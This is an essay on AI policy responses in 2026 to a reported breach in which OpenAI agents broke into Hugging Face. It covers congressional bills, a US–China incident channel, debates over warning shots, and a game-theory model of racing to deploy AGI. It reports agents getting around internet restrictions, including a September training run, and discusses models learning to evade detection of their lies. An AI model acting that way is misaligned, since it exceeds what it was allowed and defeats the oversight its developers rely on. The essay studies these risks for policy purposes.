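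A deadline for hiring an auditor is easier to check than a general promise to be careful. Meeting it is little evidence of safety, however, because a company can do so before the auditor has examined anything. Much depends on what the government does with the audit results. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises an interview in which Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, said that officials were not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards, while officials would keep the power to verify compliance. He also argued against slowing AI development, because America's adversaries would continue theirs.

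### Bills in Congress

Three bills appeared in the week of OpenAI's admission. Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, which Tech Policy Press (2026) describes as a framework for testing frontier models before release. Two more followed on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, plan for severe risks and submit to outside review. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

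Other proposals came in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the breach when they announced the bill on 9 September. The bill would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying, tracking and controlling AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. In mid-September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills, including Sanders's.

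By December the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that share a basic design. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated and could block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Few binding details, and no federal safety standards | Democratic; the original Republican co-author had not joined the new version |
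| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs a licence before it can release an advanced model | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions | One Republican and two Democrats |

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to addressing the problem that the July breach exposed. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before it sold them. OpenAI never meant to release the model most responsible for the breach. A company would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against others. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the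 draft's biggest weakness.

Congress has been slow to act on its many AI bills. Senator Ted Cruz postponed a committee session on AI legislation in late July because the parties could not agree. In September, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quotes him calling the process "frustratingly slow". As of 4 December, there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

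House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts its membership at more than two dozen. The members plan to investigate AI malfunctions and brief Congress quickly. This is a modest but sensible reform, because a legislature that depends on the responsible company for its facts will struggle to learn from an accident. However, a caucus cannot compel a company to hand over its records.

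### What the dates rule out

Several of the measures that would apply to an event like the breach predate it. The table shows the status of each in early December.

| Measure | Status | Start | Did the breach cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laws in California and New York | Enacted | 2025 | No |
| Illinois's audit law | Enacted | Before the breach | No |
| Federal vetting of new models | Voluntary, under an executive order | 2 June 2026 | No |
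| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Draft published 4 June | Not the original, but perhaps the revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 23 July | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Voluntary, over | August | Partly |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | 9 September | Largely, on its sponsors' account |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed | September | Possibly |
| White House accord | Voluntary | 29 September | Probably, along with other events |
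| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | Proposed | November–December | Probably in part |

Every enacted law in the table predates the breach. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published five weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. That draft already covered some near misses. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident.

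The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's admission, but its sponsors probably had a proposal ready and used the news as an opportunity to introduce it, as Kingdon's model would predict. Two days is very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party. The text also fits the event poorly, because its definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, and the breach began in a structured test. Someone drafting the bill with Hugging Face in mind would probably not have left that gap.

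A demonstration of what a model could do had already begun to change policy in Washington in the spring, before any accident did. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, senior Trump officials had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to block state safety laws. On 2 June the president signed the order on voluntary vetting, which Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes as an attempt to balance cybersecurity against support for the industry. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic said the same week that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

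The changes to the FRONTIER Act are the best evidence that later events made a difference. The June draft included a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models. By late November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. None of the three leading proposals in December would override stronger state laws, which had been a central aim of the main federal draft six months earlier.

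Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the breach. Between June and December, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, one of its researchers resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The Democrats also won an election. The breach plausibly made the later events more persuasive, but the news reached every comparable country, so none can serve as a control for the United States. The events of 2026 could lend some support to the argument, made in 2020, that a series of smaller failures might persuade as many people as one big one.

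### What voters said

The midterm elections of 3 November gave the Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate from January. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues thought voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

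The poll does not show what that mandate is for. Voters who feared that AI would escape human control and voters angry about a data centre next door would have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so concerns about electricity, water and land probably explain a good part of the 56%. In a September survey about the technology itself, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". We can't tell how much the incidents added to that figure without responses to the same question from before July.

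Public concern may still matter more than its exact cause. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters gave presidents no credit for preparing for natural disasters, but a politician who believes that concern about AI decided votes has a reason to prepare for an AI disaster. The new majorities will have to get a bill past Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". They also lack the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, partly because several states had begun aggressively passing their own laws.

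### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their officials had discussed AI during trade talks shortly before, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments would also speed up work on communication in military crises. They also planned a broader dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

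Before leaving for a summit in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other directly to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Direct alerts would have been useful in July if the agents had broken into a Chinese company. Hugging Face needed five days to learn who was responsible, and a government that suspected a foreign attack might not have waited that long to respond.

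Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

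It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round, or whether the incident channel is working yet. The leaders' own conversation doesn't show that the channel works, because a working channel needs named officials who will answer at any hour. Relations were also strained that week, after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

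### The four tests so far

Governments have officially recognized only part of the danger. The accord names one symptom, models that hack into systems they should not touch, and China's president has spoken of keeping AI under human control. But the American president, who signed the accord, rejects the larger danger. The task force's report, due around 1 February, will be a better guide to his government's official view, especially if it discusses loss of control as well as hacking by criminals and rival states.

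Governments have adopted few binding measures. The United States has a new task force, an accord it cannot enforce and several serious bills. If Congress passes one of the bills in 2027, the breach may have done more to strengthen the law than to bring it about.

It is too early to know whether these changes will last. By early December, the accord's first deadline had not passed, so the government had not yet had to decide how to respond to a company that missed one. OpenAI's first pause ended after two weeks, but pauses are meant to be temporary, and the new monitoring rules matter more. Those rules will be most at risk when a competitor releases a better model and the checks are delaying OpenAI's response.

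No emergency has yet put the accord or the US–China channel to a real test, but OpenAI's new safeguards have had a small one. On 20 September an agent in training again got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the run. In May, similar behaviour had continued for weeks after a team first noticed it. OpenAI seems to react faster now, but its agents could still get around their internet restrictions.

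## Would a near miss in AI lead governments to act together?

A near miss in AI could make companies more careful, lead one government to pass a law, or persuade several governments to make binding commitments to each other. A company can change its rules within a week, but a law needs a majority, and an international agreement also needs each government to believe the others will keep it. Much of the disagreement about warning shots comes from people having different outcomes in mind. The arguments for pessimism are weakest for companies and strongest for governments acting together.

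### Soares's argument from COVID-19

In early 2021 Nate Soares advised people who worry about large-scale risks to press governments for better policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. By 2022 he thought the practice run had failed. His argument has four premises:

1. COVID-19 warned governments that an engineered or escaped pathogen could kill millions of people.
2. A cheap remedy was available, namely a ban on gain-of-function research. Governments often pay for this research themselves, and few people except the researchers would lose from a ban.
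3. Governments did not adopt the ban, although people tried to persuade them.
4. AI is a harder case, because companies expect enormous profits from it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

Soares concluded that if governments fail to respond well after a real pandemic, which is the easier case, nobody should rely on them to do so after a warning shot in AI.

Soares's premise that governments did nothing was nearly true when he wrote, but in July 2026 the United States prohibited federal funding for the most dangerous of this research. One critic with experience of policy work pointed out that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform. On that timescale, Soares judged too early, and the American prohibition arrived about when one would expect. But reform that slow could come too late if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away. The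 prohibition also does little for international coordination, since other countries have not followed.

Critics also asked how hard anyone had pushed for pandemic preparedness. Congress dropped about $30 billion for it from a large spending bill, and one critic blamed this partly on the lack of a public campaign for the money. If few people pressed for a measure, its failure is weaker evidence of whether governments can respond to a warning.

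Governments may also find it easier to agree on the cause of an AI incident than on the cause of COVID-19. Nobody has established whether research caused the pandemic, so governments that doubted the link had less reason to ban the research. By contrast, OpenAI's records showed within days whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The most common objection was that COVID-19 is only one case, and governments can fail at one task yet do well at a harder one. Critics cited three successes: the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. In all three, governments acted before the disaster they feared. One critic suggested that governments are more likely to act when the harm would be sudden, workable options already exist, advisers are influential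 and the decision makers might suffer personally. The year 2000 problem also had a fixed deadline. A near miss in AI would be sudden, but governments would not know from it when the next accident would happen.

A defender of Soares replied that Soares does not think governments always fail. He thinks AI requires them to do better than they ever have, so a list of easier successes is not enough.

Nuclear non-proliferation is the best counterexample, because many governments had strong reasons to want the bomb, yet only nine countries have it today. Stopping them was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they had leverage over many of those countries because they protected them. In AI, the United States and China would have to restrain themselves as well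 as everyone else. AI is also profitable, unlike nuclear weapons. The comparison is more encouraging about enforcement, since few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, much as few countries could once enrich uranium.

Governments have also destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons, but those weapons had become much less useful in wars between major powers. One participant said the pattern is that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them.

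How much this matters depends on what governments would have to do. Soares anticipated the reply that AI might need only modest help from them, and admitted that he did not really understand that view. Governments already know how to handle audits, incident reports and export controls, so his pessimism is much more reasonable if safety requires a worldwide halt than if those measures would be enough. Several readers also objected that he had left out companies, which could respond to a warning by slowing down or spending more on safety without waiting for a law. Companies did act first in 2026, but only briefly.

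### Would gradual progress give us time to learn?

Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, had compared the two risks in 2020, while the pandemic was still spreading. She challenged the hope that AI will be manageable if it improves gradually. In this debate, "gradually" meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, people should have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

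Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had the experience of SARS, but many did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice from China, but most failed to build up testing or buy protective equipment. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Acting in time meant acting before there was a consensus, and risking looking hysterical.

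One participant objected that AI allows more learning than a pandemic does. A powerful system may have new effects, but the reasons it pursues the wrong goals will probably be the same as in weaker systems, so researchers can look for solutions early. Another participant answered that governments had failed at familiar problems too, such as approving tests quickly. The first participant conceded this but still thought AI was different, because most institutions had reacted to COVID-19 in about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a technology that develops over years.

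A crisis makes people act quickly, but gradual progress in AI might never produce a week in which everything else has to wait. Some expected the effects of AI to be obvious because people would use it every day. Krakovna replied that familiarity could also reassure users. Somebody with a harmless robot at home may find it hard to believe that a more capable system could be dangerous.

She later became slightly more hopeful, because she thought governments had generally reacted faster to the omicron variant than to the original virus. Institutions may improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. South Korea's experience with MERS supports this. If the same is true of AI, a series of similar small incidents would prepare governments better than one large, unfamiliar accident.

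The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defines warning shots as power-seeking that people catch in weaker AI systems, explains why a series of them might stop too early. The period in which systems are clever enough to seek power but too naive to hide it could be short. As systems get better at avoiding detection, their developers may believe they have solved the problem.

A warning may also lead to a poor fix. If a company penalises a model for lying, it may teach the model to avoid only the lies that people detect. Even if everyone knows the fixes are inadequate, some developers may continue because they think the risk is small or the reward is worth it. Their more cautious competitors will then feel pressure to follow. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and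 scientists had begun to agree about it in the 1980s, yet the problem kept growing. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

An international agreement could reduce the pressure on developers to follow reckless competitors, but it would do less about hidden faults and bad repairs. If governments agreed only that developers must fix the faults they find, every developer could comply while the most dangerous faults remained.

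### Eight criteria for a warning that works

Some accidents are more likely to persuade people than others. One framework from August 2026 proposes eight criteria for an AI warning shot that leads to effective action:

- **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen.
- **Timely:** it happens while prevention is still possible.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
- **Sudden:** it happens fast enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
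- **Unexpected:** it surprises the people whose minds have to change.
- **Attributed:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- **Backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development, not enthusiastic about it.
- **Response available:** a worked-out policy already exists, with well-placed people to argue for it.

The table summarises how the framework applies to two of the disasters people most often expect. It leaves out the available response, which depends on what people have prepared rather than on the kind of accident.

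| Criterion | Pandemic caused with the help of AI | AI cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since safeguards are imperfect | Plausible, since similar attacks have already happened |
| Timely | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, because people may get used to a slow increase in attacks |
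| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the damage or the AI's part in it is extraordinary |
| Attributed | Doubtful | Fairly easy |
| Backlash | Unlikely | Doubtful, because people may want AI for defence |

A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but investigators might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. The virus might show no sign of AI design. The developer's records of the attacker's conversation with the model would help only if the developer had kept them, recognised the danger and chosen to cooperate. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or run a model on his own computers. Scientists would also be using AI to develop vaccines, which would give governments a reason to speed up AI development.

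People are now so used to cyberattacks that even a serious one may not surprise them. An attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. A technically less impressive attack drew a bigger reaction in 2021, when criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved, although the attackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. If a hostile state is responsible for an attack, people will probably blame that state and demand better AI for their own country.

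The framework gives good reason to doubt that a big enough disaster will persuade everybody. If an event had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, it would meet all of them only about 6% of the time. But this estimate is too pessimistic, because the criteria overlap and some successful warnings failed several of them. The bird flu scare of 2005 harmed nobody in the United States but still led to a large budget and a new agency. The ozone hole was also a successful warning, although it was hardly visceral, since nobody could see it.

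Whether backlash is necessary also depends on the policy one wants. The people behind the framework want an immediate halt to progress in general AI, which may well require public hostility. Someone who wants compulsory audits might need only a public that likes AI and expects it to be safe, as airline passengers expect planes to be.

None of the eight criteria concerns relations between governments. An attack in one country could meet all eight and lead only to a national law. The five conditions for an international agreement include harm across borders and an institution where governments can negotiate, and a near miss in AI may meet neither condition.

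### How much would a disaster change sceptics' minds?

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict how future evidence would change their own views on AI. It recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, and had them work through their disagreement in April and May. The concerned group were experts, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. According to the institute's summary, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

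The sceptics reportedly expected their estimate to rise only from 0.10% to 0.25% if a series of escalating AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They expected a larger rise, to about 1%, if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. These figures come from a later discussion of the study.

These increases look tiny partly because the sceptics started so low. By Bayes' rule, going from 0.10% to 0.25% means they consider the disaster about 2.5 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Somebody who started at 10% and read the evidence the same way would reach about 22%. The sceptics would need about six such disasters, each providing equally strong and independent evidence, to reach the concerned group's 20%.

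The test result counts for about four times as much as the disaster. This makes sense because a disaster that kills 100,000 people could be caused by terrorists or a programming error, while a system that copies itself and avoids shutdown demonstrates the ability that people fear. For these sceptics, a harmless near miss that showed this ability would be better evidence than a deadly accident that did not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not provide this evidence, as there was no sign that they could have kept OpenAI from stopping them.

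However, a forecaster's estimate of the final risk is a poor measure of how alarmed they are. They could take a disaster very seriously but hardly change their estimate if they expected it to frighten governments into strict regulation that would bring the risk back down. The study was also small, and superforecasters are not typical of the officials who would have to act.

Officials may not need to share the concerned group's estimate either, because a government can pay to prevent a catastrophe without believing that one is likely. One of the eleven sceptics later wrote that the sceptics broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk was frighteningly high and that AI risk was a serious, neglected problem.

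### A race that a warning might not stop

Governments and companies could take a warning seriously and still carry on, because each fears that its rival will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* turns this fear into a mathematical model, in which two rivals decide whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The rivals can be companies or states. The model uses five quantities:

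- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the rival who deploys second.
- *π* is the probability that the system is safe.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each rival.
- *I* is the cost of deploying the system.

The rival who deploys first can expect (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The one who lets the other go first can expect *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. A catastrophe costs both of them the same, so the term with *D* cancels out when they compare the two options. Each prefers to deploy first if

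(1 − 2*S*)*πV* > *I*.

This condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a government that holds back can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more reluctant to attack.

Suppose that *V* is 30, *π* is 80%, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first has an expected value of 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −20. Both rivals therefore want to deploy first, even though they expect a loss. The paper calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which in this example runs from *V* = 12.5 to *V* = 37.5.

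| Case | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | −6 | −20 | Deploy first |
| A warning doubles the estimated cost of a catastrophe to 200 | −26 | −40 | Deploy first |
| A warning cuts the estimated chance of safety to 30% | −71 | −70 | Let the rival go first |
| The first to deploy must also pay 80 if the system fails | −22 | −20 | Let the rival go first |
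| The loser gets 30% of the value | −13.2 | −12.8 | Let the rival go first |

If both rivals would rather let the other go first, neither deploys and the catastrophe does not happen.

When a warning doubles the estimated harm from a catastrophe, both options become worse by the same amount, so nobody's choice changes. The suicide region grows, running from 12.5 to 62.5. The paper therefore concludes that warning shots alone will not stop the race.

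That conclusion is too strong, because the condition still depends on *π*. An accident usually teaches people more about how likely their systems are to fail than about how bad a catastrophe would be. In the example, a warning stops the race if it cuts the estimated chance of safety below one in three. If the prize is larger, the estimate has to fall further, to below about 3% for a prize of 300.

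Rivals may also disagree about whose system is safer. If each believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%, each has a further reason to deploy first, worth 10 in this example, and would do so even if the prize were worth almost nothing. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe doubles this incentive to 20, so a warning could speed up the race between two developers who each think their own system is safer.

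Liability works because only the rival who deploys has to pay. If the prize is 30, any penalty above 70 removes the incentive to go first. A catastrophe costs each rival 100 (*D*), so the penalty has to be 200 (2*D*) for their choices to match what would be best for both of them at any size of prize. According to the paper, nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as security, but smaller penalties would still help, above all against disasters that people survive.

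The paper also proposes making developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In the equation, they pay only if the system fails. A certain penalty could be smaller, because in the example a certain loss of a little over 14 deters as much as a one-in-five chance of losing a little over 70.

A government can impose such a liability rule on its own companies but not on foreign ones. If an American company faces liability and its Chinese rival doesn't, the rival still has an incentive to go first. One government could therefore use liability to slow a race between companies in its own country, but slowing a race between countries would require an agreement between them.

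The assumption that the winner takes everything is more doubtful than the paper suggests. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union neither surrendered nor stopped its own programme. OpenAI itself expected other developers to match its models' abilities soon. The training pauses of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a race in which second place is worth nothing, although they were short and nobody was about to deploy AGI. However, AGI might improve itself so quickly that a lead of months would become permanent. Nobody knows whether it would, but governments may race if they merely believe so.

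The calculation also assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. The paper discusses a contrary model from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which rivals can keep to an agreement if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The example shows how a warning could make such an agreement possible. With a prize of 50, a rival who deploys alone can expect to gain 10, so it would break any agreement to wait. If a warning doubles the estimated harm from a catastrophe, the same rival can expect to lose 10 and would rather wait, provided it trusts the other to wait as well.

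A warning may not make any government stop alone, but it can make an agreement worth keeping. Governments would still need a reason to trust each other to comply, such as inspections or monitoring of computer chips. According to the paper, monitoring would make the race less intense while both rivals were far from AGI, but might cause a final sprint once one saw that the other was close. The paper recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the benefits, so that the rival who is behind has less to fear.

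### Preparing without relying on a disaster

People who want to use a warning need to have a proposal ready before it comes and to explain the event quickly afterwards. Research on news coverage suggests that the first accounts influence whether people see an accident as one company's mistake or as a problem with the technology. One plan for AI warning shots puts the time available at two or three days. But governments may be just as ready to respond badly. If somebody proved that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, governments might agree to stop risky research, or they might expand their own programmes and keep them more secret.

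Campaigners could also agree on triggers in advance by asking officials now which observation would persuade them that action was needed, and recording the answer. It would be better still if officials committed to a specific measure. The trigger should probably be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a model copied itself to an outside server without being told to. In experiments on climate change, people found the problem more urgent when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a temperature graph. A clear threshold may also help people notice a danger that grows a little with each new model.

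One problem with triggers is that whoever has to pay will want a high threshold, as the World Bank's pandemic bonds showed. Another is that AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models and may lose business by revealing it, so a trigger needs outside testing, compulsory incident reports or protection for whistleblowers. By the time the trigger is met, hospitals and banks may depend on the system, and a small repair will look much more attractive than switching it off. But if campaigners raise the alarm over every minor fault, people may not listen to them when a serious one occurs.

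Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues against hoping for warning shots. She finds it callous to wish for a disaster that one is supposed to be preventing, and she expects most disasters to fail as warnings. In her example, an AI system that controls machines in intensive care kills several thousand patients to reduce their suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation, and some start to debate whether such patients should have been on life support.

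Elmore thinks a warning works only on people who already know what it would mean. They must quickly recognise the event as evidence of danger and know what to do next. She gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She had long thought about what it would imply if a computer could hold a conversation, and she says most of the persuasion happened then. Within months of seeing a computer do it, she had left her job to campaign.

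This is compatible with the criterion that a warning should be unexpected, as long as the event surprises people who already know how to interpret it. Elmore's argument also supports agreed triggers, which settle in advance what an event means. She is more sceptical of detailed scenarios, because people may take them for predictions and miss a danger that arrives in another form. She would rather teach a general view of the risk and a simple default of pausing whatever may be dangerous and investigating.

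One reader objected that people who expect sudden opportunities should behave differently from those who expect slow persuasion. The first group might keep some proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials before asking for anything, and avoid claims that would damage their credibility today. Elmore saw no conflict, as long as enough people keep doing the slow work. Her strongest point is that this work has value even if no disaster happens, whereas a plan that depends on a disaster fails if the disaster never comes, comes too late or confuses everyone.

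The preparation needed depends on who is supposed to act. A company can write a trigger for action into its own rules, as OpenAI did after the breach of Hugging Face, but it can also rewrite the rule when a competitor gets ahead. A government can pass a law that gives a regulator emergency powers in advance, so that it does not have to find a majority during the crisis, but that law applies only within its own jurisdiction.

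Several governments would find it easier to agree on modest steps to take after an incident than to promise to halt development. For example, they might agree that if an AI system attacked computers in another country, they would share technical records within a day and meet within a week. This would not end a race, but each government could check whether the others kept a small promise before it had to rely on a large one. A draft agreement would be useful even if governments rejected it at first, just as the voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents were useful after Chernobyl.
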